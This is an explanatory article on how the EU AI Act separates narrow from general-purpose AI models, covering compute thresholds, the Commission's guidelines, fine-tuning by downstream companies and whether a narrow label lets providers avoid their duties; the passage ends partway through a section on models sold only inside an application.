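# Narrow or general-purpose: how AI models are classified, and whether a narrow label can avoid the rules

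## What separates a narrow model from a general one, and what depends on the label?

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, while a narrow model is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI used in its chatbot ChatGPT, is general-purpose because it can draft letters, write software and answer questions about medicine. A model that can only forecast the weather is narrow.

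The difference between narrow and general models became legally important with the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The first draft, from 2021, dealt with AI made for particular jobs, such as sorting job applicants or identifying people from biometric data. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the arrival of powerful language models in late 2022 pushed legislators to add general-purpose AI. According to the summary in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act now regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Several American laws and many companies' voluntary safety commitments apply only to general-purpose models or to the most capable ones, called "frontier" models. A developer may therefore gain by calling a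 model narrow. Whether that description is true depends on what "narrow" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

"Narrow" can describe the data a model learned from, the tasks it can do, or the use a company sells it for. A model can be narrow in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a company trains a large language model on web pages, books and computer code, finishes by training it on statutes, judgments and contracts, and sells it to law firms as a legal assistant.

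The company sells the model as a narrow one, and every brochure and contract mentions only legal work. Only the last round of training was limited to legal data, and that round may be a tiny part of the whole, so the claim that the company "trained the model on legal data" would be true but misleading. The model's abilities are probably not narrow. Unless the extra training damaged what the model had learned before, a lawyer who asks it to debug a spreadsheet macro or explain a drug interaction will get a usable answer.

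Now suppose that the company trains a model from scratch on legal documents only. The model's abilities may still be wider than its label suggests. Law reports cover failed bridges, botched operations and fraudulent accounts, and a large enough model may learn something about engineering, medicine and bookkeeping from them. The company would have to test the model to find out how much. The company could also make the opposite mistake and give a narrow model a general label, for example by advertising an "assistant for everything" that does nothing well except summarise contracts.

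Each meaning also needs different evidence. Training records, which the developer holds, show what data the model was trained on. Anyone can read the sales material to see how the model is marketed. Ability is the hardest to establish, because someone has to run the model on tasks outside its advertised field and judge the results.

EU law gives most weight to what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but on which the Commission bases its enforcement, discuss a large model trained specifically to transcribe speech. Despite that training, the model falls outside the general-purpose category only if transcription is all it can do competently. A model that can also do something else, but badly, can still count as narrow. The Commission gives the example of a model for generating sound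 effects that can also produce speech, but loses coherence over a brief conversation.

### The model and the product around it

In this example, law firms would buy a product built around the model, with a login page, a database of case law, standing instructions and perhaps a filter that blocks questions unrelated to law. The AI Act has separate rules for the model and for the finished product, which it calls an AI system. The Act does not define "AI model", and Hermanns and colleagues report that the boundary is controversial, but they give a clear enough working description. In it, a model becomes usable by an ordinary person once someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface. In the summer of 2024, for example, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot were two systems built around the same model, GPT-4.

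So a narrow product can contain a general-purpose model. The filter in the legal assistant limits what a law firm's staff can do with the product, but it doesn't reduce the model's abilities. Those abilities are all available if the company also offers direct access to the model or a customer finds a way around the filter.

Hermanns and colleagues sort AI under the Act by two distinctions, model or system and general-purpose or not. The duties differ in each of the four cases:

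| | Model | System |
|---|---|---|
| Not general-purpose | Example: a model that can only transcribe speech. No direct duties. | Example: a tool that ranks job applicants. Duties depend on the use and are heavy if the use is high-risk. |
| General-purpose | Example: GPT-4. Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary, with more for the most advanced models. | Example: ChatGPT. A duty to mark synthetic content; how far other rules apply is partly unsettled. |

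The Act sets no duties specific to models that are not general-purpose, which explains most of the appeal of a narrow label (top left cell). The rules for high-risk systems can still affect such a model indirectly, because whoever builds a high-risk system has to answer for choices made in developing the model.

### Tests of purpose and tests of capability

Legislators who want to regulate only some AI need a criterion for what to cover. Schuett (2019) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that the term "artificial intelligence" is too vague for this, and that lawmakers should start from the risks they want to reduce and name the main causes of those risks. He lists three kinds of cause: technical approaches such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), applications such as facial recognition, and capabilities such as the ability to act physically on the environment.

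Capabilities and applications correspond roughly to the two kinds of legal test that matter for narrow labels. A capability-based test depends on what a model can do, which a regulator may measure directly or estimate through an easier-to-measure proxy. The usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A purpose-based test depends on what the developer says a system is for. That is not quite the same as Schuett's "application", because the customer may use the system for something else.

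Schuett also lists the requirements for a good legal definition, which help explain why lawmakers use both kinds of test. A definition should cover neither too much nor too little, be precise, and be easy to apply using information people normally have. A test based on declared purpose is easy to apply because the developer's own documents state the purpose, but it can cover too little when the risk comes from abilities those documents leave out. Capability is closer to the risk but takes a lot of effort to measure, and its proxies are flawed. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in the same guidelines that rely on it.

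The legal assistant would face both tests. Whether its model counts as general-purpose depends on what the model can do, while the product's risk class under the Act depends largely on its intended purpose, which is roughly the use the company specifies. Hermanns and colleagues find that this reliance on intended purpose makes such products hard to classify, because the company's objectives for a system may be narrower than the system's capabilities and may also differ from what the customer wants it for.

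### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

The duties fall on the provider, which in the Act means whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Four of them apply to general-purpose models at large, and the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of that article, sets them out. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
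- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the reservations of rightholders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical file must cover the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless the model is released as open source.

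A second tier of duties applies to systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. These risks include cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Open-source models are not exempt from this tier.

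Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could be fined up to EUR 300 million. For a start-up with a turnover of EUR 20 million, the maximum is still EUR 15 million, or three quarters of its annual turnover, although the fine must be proportionate. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses the Commission access to a model for evaluation or gives it misleading information on request, such as a false description of the model.

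These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to leading developers and concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

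A company whose model really is narrow avoids all of these duties, but other parts of the Act still apply. If its product is a chatbot, it must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and the Act's bans, such as the one on manipulative systems, cover narrow products too. The heavier rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Xinhua reports that some will apply from December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028. For now, a narrow classification removes duties that the Commission can already enforce, and in high-risk fields the rules that would partly replace them are at least a year away.

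### Relabelling, specialisation and Bengio's argument

A developer can seek that advantage by relabelling a model or by specialising it. Relabelling means changing how the model is described, without a matching change in what it can do, so that a rule or commitment no longer applies. The company in the example would be relabelling if it changed "assistant" to "legal assistant" on its website. Specialisation means changing the model itself, by training or by removing abilities, so that it does one kind of task better or other tasks worse. Removing the model's knowledge of chemistry and programming would be specialisation.

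Many real cases will combine specialisation with relabelling. For example, a company might give a model extra training on contracts and then announce that the model is narrow. The training is specialisation, since it makes the model better at contracts, but it may leave every other ability in place.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Mila research institute in Montreal, has argued that lawmakers should welcome specialised AI. He appeared before a Canadian parliamentary committee on 5 February 2024 to discuss the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (House of Commons of Canada, 2024). Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, asked whether the bill went too far in covering general-purpose systems. A company in his constituency was training AI to tell a scallop from a surf clam, and he feared the bill would treat the system as general-purpose.

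Bengio said no, arguing that general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if misused and that their harms are the least certain. He added that a law requiring more oversight of general systems would encourage developers to build more specialised ones. He saw little downside to this, because most users in business, science and medicine want a system that is very good at one kind of question. Developers can also restrict a large language model's knowledge to certain questions, he said, which makes it "much more innocuous". He did not discuss the scallop example, but a model that can only sort shellfish is narrow on any test of ability.

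If Bengio is right, a developer that narrows its model to escape the rules for general models is doing what those rules should encourage. Only relabelling a model without narrowing it is evasion, because the developer avoids the duties while the public still bears the risk.

Todd Bailey, general counsel of the Canadian organisation Scale AI, disagreed in his own testimony on the bill, reproduced on openparliament.ca. He called the focus on general-purpose technology "a little bit misguided", arguing that small language models are better than large ones at targeted tasks and could cause some of the same harms, or perhaps worse ones. If so, a push towards specialised models would shift some of the danger to those models rather than remove it. The bill never became law, so Canada did not test either view.

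Bengio's argument also assumes a specialised model that no longer "knows everything about the world", which is a much stronger condition than extra training in one field. The incentive he had in mind works only if developers can't get the same relief from the rules by just describing the model differently. Removing abilities takes work and may make a product worse, so a developer who can avoid the rules with a new description, which takes almost no effort, has little reason to change the model.

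## How does EU law decide that a model is general-purpose?

A model's category under the AI Act depends on the one-sentence definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). No authority classifies models before they go on sale, so the provider has to apply the definition to its own model first. The Commission may later disagree, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

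### The definition, phrase by phrase

The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, begins broadly. It covers any AI model, including one "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training a model learns from raw material that nobody has labelled, for example by predicting the next word of a text. The word "including" makes this an illustration, so a developer can't leave the category by choosing another training method. Recital 97 also mentions unsupervised and reinforcement learning. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation.)

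The model must be "capable of competently performing" a wide variety of tasks and must display "significant generality". Because the test is what the model is capable of, tasks count even if no customer uses the model for them. "Competently" sets a minimum quality, which the sound-effects model's incoherent speech failed to reach. The Act doesn't specify how well a model must perform or how wide its range of tasks must be, and it gives no method for counting tasks. Drafting a contract, summarising a judgment and explaining a statute could count as three tasks or as the single task of legal work.

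Under the next phrase, which is the most relevant to domain labels, a model that meets these conditions is general-purpose "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free. Recital 97's examples are software libraries, direct download, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's program send requests to the model. Read strictly, the phrase concerns how the model is supplied, so a lawyer might argue that it leaves open whether the provider's description of the model matters.

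That argument fails because the definition of a general-purpose model doesn't depend on how the provider describes it. The Act defines "intended purpose", the use a provider specifies, only for AI systems, and the definition of a general-purpose model doesn't use that term. According to recital 97, the definition should be based on a model's "key functional characteristics". So the company with the legal assistant wouldn't change its model's category by writing "for legal use only" on its website.

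Other companies must also be able to integrate the model into a variety of systems or applications, which almost any language model allows. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release, but this exclusion ends once the model goes on the market.

Recitals 98 and 99 come closer to a measurable test. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) "should be considered to display significant generality" if they were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. Neither recital specifies how much data counts as large. Taken literally, recital 98 would also cover a billion-parameter weather model trained by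 self-supervision, although such a model may do nothing except forecast.

### The Commission's working test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an "indicative criterion" that is easier for providers to check. A model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

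The Commission chose compute partly because it had no better measure. It considers a complete list of qualifying tasks unfeasible, because general models have too many uses, and it wanted a test that would not burden the many companies that must classify their own models. Recital 98 refers to both model size and the amount of data. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so one threshold can account for both, and a provider can estimate compute without testing the model. The Commission may later use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

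The threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is the amount of compute that developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data. This is not high by industry standards. One of the Commission's reference models took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, a common type of AI processor, and the Commission estimates its compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the threshold in less than two and a half days.

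The second part of the criterion keeps it from covering large models of every kind, as a compute threshold alone would. The Commission argues that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but includes those that work from text because they can produce many different things.

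The definition takes precedence over the criterion. Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks generality or can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model that misses the criterion can also, exceptionally, be general-purpose if it is general enough and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In its FAQ, the European Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". A company therefore can't make a versatile model narrow by keeping its compute just under 10^23, although the Commission would then have less reason to look at it.

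### Large models that stay outside

The guidelines illustrate the exception with hypothetical models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. One is the transcription model described earlier, another turns text into speech, and a third composes songs from prompts and lyrics. The song model meets the criterion because singing counts as speech, but it isn't general-purpose if making music is all it can do competently.

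Models that play chess or video games, or that simulate the weather, are easier to classify. If they can't produce language, or images or video from text, they don't meet the second part of the criterion, and their narrow abilities confirm that they aren't general-purpose. The Commission is therefore not following recital 98 literally, since a weather model could easily have a billion parameters.

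The guidelines are less consistent about two image models, one that sharpens low-resolution pictures and one that fills in damaged areas. The Commission says both meet the criterion because they can generate images, then excludes them as narrow. But the criterion covers only models that make images from text, which these need not do. The reasoning seems to be left over from an earlier draft, which covered image generation in general. Either way, neither model is classified as general-purpose.

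All these conclusions hold only if the model has no wider abilities. A company whose transcription model can also answer questions about the recording and write a follow-up letter could not rely much on the example, even if it trained the model specifically to transcribe.

The examples also give little guidance to a company with a legal or medical model. Each excluded model does one kind of task, such as turning sound into text or choosing a chess move, and none writes open-ended text about a professional field. The closest example is a model that the Commission counts as general-purpose, trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources. The legal assistant's model started out in much the same way. The guidelines give no example of a model trained from scratch on legal documents alone.

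### The code model that disappeared

In April 2025 the Commission's AI Office published a draft of the guidelines for comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. It included a closer example, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP only on computer code. The model met the draft's criterion for a general-purpose model, but the AI Office accepted that the provider might be able to argue that it was not one, because it could competently perform only "a narrow set of tasks (coding)".

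The final guidelines no longer contain this example. A footnote instead specifies that "text" includes code, so a code model above the threshold meets both parts of the criterion. The two versions differ in other ways too:

| | Draft, April 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Outputs covered | Text or images | Language as text or speech; images or video made from text |
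| Effect of meeting the criterion | Presumed general-purpose unless evidence shows otherwise | An indication, with exceptions |
| Model trained only on code | May rebut the presumption, since coding is narrow | No example; code counts as text |

The change doesn't make every code model general-purpose. A provider can still rely on paragraph 20 and show that its model can do nothing but code, but it can no longer cite the example that would have made the argument easy. In its section on the definition, the Commission doesn't explain why it left the example out. It may have decided that coding isn't narrow, or preferred to judge such models one by one.

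There are good grounds for the first view. Transcription is a single operation that turns sound into text, while coding is a whole field of work that includes writing a payroll program, looking for a security flaw and explaining an old system to a new employee. The AI Office could call coding a narrow set of tasks only if it counted the field as a single unit. Legal work and medicine would then be narrow too, and a domain label would almost be enough to classify a model as narrow. But if tasks are split finely enough, even transcription could cover a wide range of them, such as transcribing interviews, lectures and court hearings. Neither the Act nor the final guidelines specify which method to use.

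The higher threshold, by contrast, helped small developers in every field. The draft based its figure on four models with 1 billion to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In the final version, the Commission explains that it dropped several of these models because universities or non-profit organisations had built them purely for research, and they were not typical of models the Act should cover.

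The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026, although the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to both 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. The European Commission's page for the guidelines gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compared the final text with the draft two weeks later. Mayer Brown also describes the same 10^23 threshold, so its July date is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025. The AI Office published a new list of frequently asked questions in 2026, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises, but this left the guidelines in place.

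### Estimating training compute

A provider can estimate the compute of a typical language model from two numbers. The guidelines give the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The factor of six reflects how training works. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

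One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is below the threshold, although the model has nearly four times the billion parameters that recital 98 mentions, and 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of data by most standards. Another reference model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23. The Commission's criterion covers it, even though it is too small for recital 98. Guidelines can't override the Act or its recitals, so the provider of the larger model would be unwise to rely on the formula alone.

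For a code model just above the threshold, take 7 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens of source code:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP

If the company left out 8% of the data and trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, the result would be 9.7 × 10^22, just under the threshold. Users would probably barely be able to tell the two models apart. A company could plan to stay below the threshold, since it chooses the model's size and the amount of training data before training starts.

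The Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that honestly reports 9.7 × 10^22 would be within that margin even if the true figure were 1.2 × 10^23. Providers must record their assumptions, which can affect the estimate as much as the data do.

The Commission's second method for estimating training compute multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The estimate therefore depends on the share assumed. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, the AI Office first assumed 56% and arrived at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In the final guidelines, the Commission assumed 50% for what appears to be the same model, which gives 1.08 × 10^23, rounded to 10^23.

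A more serious weakness is that only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts toward the 10^23 threshold. Many developers make small models by distillation, in which the small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count, even though the small model inherits some of its abilities. A distilled model may therefore be much more versatile than one would expect from its compute. If it falls below the threshold, only the exception for such models can bring it into the general-purpose category.

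### The 10^25 threshold for systemic risk

The threshold for systemic-risk models is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act itself sets this threshold, as a presumption, whereas the 10^23 figure comes from non-binding guidelines. The Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold as technology changes.

The count is also broader at this level, covering all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate artificial training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the count includes the compute for all 100. When a model is distilled from a larger one, the count again excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

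The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can begin before the model exists. Providers allocate computing resources in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before the main training run starts, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it.

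Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can use the same notice to argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. The provider must prove this. It would normally use actual or forecast benchmark results to try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the guidelines strongly advise it to add details of the model's architecture, data and training. Its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. Safety measures are not a valid ground, because the Commission considers that a risky model with good safeguards is still a systemic-risk model and that the safeguards are part of the provider's obligations.

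The provider must comply while it waits for a decision. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The meaning of "most advanced" also changes over time, since the Commission doesn't tie the term to a fixed level of ability.

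The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The criteria are in an annex to the Act, and a separate Commission FAQ says they allow it to consider a model's autonomy and use of tools. A provider that objects must wait six months and give objective, detailed and new reasons. If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can also designate the model, and the provider risks a fine. The Commission must publish a list of all systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

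A company could use this procedure to argue that its specialised model falls short of the most advanced models, but it would have to prove that, and it would be conceding that the model is general-purpose. If it instead takes the position that the model isn't general-purpose, it avoids the procedure, because Article 52 applies only to general-purpose models. This is true at any level of compute. A developer could train a code model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, conclude that it can only code, and have no duty to notify anyone if that conclusion is correct.

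### Does a provider have to tell anyone?

The rules on general-purpose models don't require a provider to report its conclusion that a model falls outside them. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the full guidelines, lists the documents that providers should submit to the AI Office. The list includes systemic-risk notifications, requests for reassessment and reports of serious incidents, but no declaration that a model is narrow. The provider also doesn't need to publish its compute estimate, test the model on tasks outside its field or record its reasoning.

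Providers of ordinary general-purpose models, those below 10^25 FLOP, don't have to submit a notification either. But they must publish a summary of the training content, which shows the public that they accept the classification. A provider that decides its model is narrow publishes nothing, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it decided carefully, chose the convenient answer, or never considered the question.

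The Act exempts some products used in high-risk fields from its rules for high-risk systems because they perform only a minor task, such as preparing material for a human decision. According to Mayer Brown, companies must still register these exempt systems in an EU database. This gives the authorities a record to check, but no such record exists for a model whose provider considers it narrow.

The Commission would have to find a misclassified model by other means. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The Commission's formal powers are harder to use against a provider that denies being covered. For instance, its implementing regulation on evaluations allows it to issue decisions requesting access to "a general-purpose AI model". A provider could resist such a decision by disputing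 that its model is general-purpose, and the Commission might then have to make its case from public information or its own tests of the product.

A provider that misclassifies its model in good faith is still subject to the correct duties from the start, although the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. According to Mätzler, the AI Office assumed in the first formal requests for information that companies had checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. A company that calls its model narrow would therefore be prudent to keep records of its compute estimate and of results from tests outside the advertised field, even though the Act doesn't oblige it to produce either.

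## Does a specialised version or product made from a general model fall outside the rules?

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of general text. By the Commission's formula, the training uses 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is between the thresholds for general-purpose models (10^23) and systemic-risk models (10^25), so the developer has only the four basic duties.

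Suppose someone turns the model into a medical one. The developer might fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset) and rename it, or another company might do the fine-tuning. The developer might instead leave the model unchanged and sell it only inside a medical application, or keep it for its own staff. The duties differ in each case.

### The developer fine-tunes and renames its own model

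If the developer fine-tunes the model on clinical guidelines and sells it under a new name, the European Commission still counts it as the same model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the "large pre-training run", the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. Any work the provider does on the model after that run is treated as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release, and even if the provider hires a contractor to do it.

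The Commission adopted this rule because it is hard to tell whether a modified model is a new one. Developers compress their models, merge the parameters of different versions and distil large models into small ones. Under the rule, the developer has to keep its technical documentation up to date as the model changes, and its copyright policy has to cover the medical texts. The rule applies however little training the developer does. Orrick points out that the compute threshold for creating a new model applies only to other companies.

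Specialisation can even increase the developer's duties, because the compute used in later training counts towards the threshold for systemic risk. If the developer used another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to teach the model to reason about diagnoses, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25, and the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law. The Commission therefore expects providers below the threshold to track their compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

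The lifecycle rule may also limit the use of distillation to get below 10^23 FLOP. The Commission lists distillation among the ways a provider develops a model, and the annex to its guidelines allows that a distilled model and its larger "parent" may be the same model. The Commission doesn't explain when they are the same, so a developer that distils its own general model into a small medical one can't be sure that it has a separate model with a low compute count.

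A developer could challenge the lifecycle rule in court. Recital 97 says that general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", and it doesn't limit this to changes by other companies. The Commission applies the sentence mainly to such changes, but its guidelines aren't binding.

The rule is also unclear when a developer really does make its model narrow. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, note that modifying a model until it is narrow is one way to avoid the general-purpose duties. They would count a language model as narrow only if all it could do was something like completing or summarising text. A medical model that answers open questions would not qualify, even if it had forgotten everything outside medicine.

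The Commission doesn't explain how such a model fits its view that a model remains the same model throughout its lifecycle. The Act's definition depends on what a model can do, so a developer that released only the narrowed version would have a good argument that the duties don't apply. If the Commission rejected that argument, developers would lose the incentive to specialise that Bengio hoped the law would create.

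### Another company fine-tunes the model

Suppose a medical software company fine-tunes the model. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes such a company as the typical downstream modifier, one that adapts a model to a sector or function before building it into its own product. The Act doesn't specify when the company becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission considers it the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

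When a company retrains all the parameters of a model, the number of parameters is the same in both rounds of training. It therefore cancels out when one divides the new compute by the old:

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original

The company would thus have to train the model on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion, which is far more text than any hospital has. The table shows three possible amounts of extra training:

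| Extra training data | Compute | Share of original compute | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.013% | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.67% | No |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 40% | Yes |

Two billion tokens is about 1.5 billion words. That is enough for a substantial medical fine-tune, but the company would need 2,500 times as much to reach the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking", since companies may use more compute for modifications in future. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would have treated modifiers of small and large models differently.

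A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute has to use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and otherwise a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Training the model on 100 billion tokens, as in the second row of the table, takes more compute than the lower threshold. A company that did this would therefore count as a provider if the developer kept its compute secret and left no way to estimate it, but not if the developer published the figure.

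The Commission's final guidelines leave out a safeguard that was in the draft. According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft would also have made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if its compute and the original compute together crossed 10^25 FLOP for the first time. They approved of this test because it kept companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting a model's development among themselves. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is above 10^25, but the second company has added only 22% and stays below the one-third threshold.

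### Who has duties after the fine-tuning?

The developer keeps all four duties for the original model. It doesn't have to document what the medical company did, and may not know about it.

If the medical company stays below the threshold, it has no duties as a model provider. A hospital software firm that buys the fine-tuned model can read the developer's documentation of the original model. But under these rules, no one has to tell the firm which patient records or textbooks the medical company used or how the new training changed the model's behaviour, and no one has to publish a summary of the medical data. The firm can ask for this information in its contract, if it has enough bargaining power.

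Above the threshold, the medical company becomes a provider, but its duties cover only the modification. Both companies may then have to comply, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The medical company would add its changes to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and training summary would cover only the data it used. If the original were a systemic-risk model, it would also take on the full set of systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

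It can be unclear which company made the modification. Many developers let customers upload data and fine-tune a model through an API while the developer keeps the parameters. The European Commission says control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who the modifier is. If the developer counts as the modifier, the medical version is part of the developer's own model and the one-third threshold doesn't apply.

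A company might also just put its own name on someone else's model. It hasn't developed the model or had it developed, so it doesn't seem to meet the Act's definition of a provider. Hacker and Holweg would still treat it as one, by analogy with the Act's rule for companies that put their name on a high-risk system. In their example, a "Prompt Company" that calls GPT-4 "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes a provider, but it could avoid this by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". A company could therefore escape a provider's duties by choosing a different name, which Hacker and Holweg consider an advantage because the rule is clear and easy to follow.

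### Small changes with large effects

The main objection to the one-third threshold is that the amount of training is a poor guide to its effect. Hacker and Holweg point to research in which even minimal fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They imagine an organisation that takes a systemic-risk model and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess or reduce the resulting chatbot's risks, because the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning and the chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the Act.

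Hacker and Holweg use the example to argue that the Act must cover at least some fine-tuners. But the one-third threshold leaves almost the same gap, because a collection of hate speech would be tiny compared with the data used to train such a model.

They propose keeping the threshold and adding a "consequence scan", a structured but fairly simple check of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed major risks. The full systemic-risk duties would apply only if the change affected systemic risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not.

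The Commission could still treat the maker of the hate-speech chatbot as a provider, because the threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. But a company that used a thousandth of the original compute will probably assume it has no duties, and it doesn't have to report its fine-tuning to anyone.

The Commission also wants to avoid turning every modifier into a provider, a concern Hacker and Holweg share. They reject the strictest option, which would require every fine-tuner to prove through comprehensive testing that the risks hadn't changed, because many small companies couldn't do it. Their own proposal would be cheaper, but it would still require every fine-tuner to do a scan, and it would rely on self-assessment even by those with the most to hide.

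Liability law fills part of the gap. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive if it substantially modifies a model, and that it may be liable under general tort law even if it isn't a provider under the AI Act. A patient harmed by a badly fine-tuned medical model might therefore be able to claim compensation. But liability law doesn't require the company to publish a training summary or give documentation to the authorities before anything goes wrong.

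### The model is sold only inside an application

In the third case, the developer builds a medical application around its model and sells only the application. Hospitals can't download the model or reach it through an API. The developer might argue that it has put a medical product on the market, not a general-purpose model.

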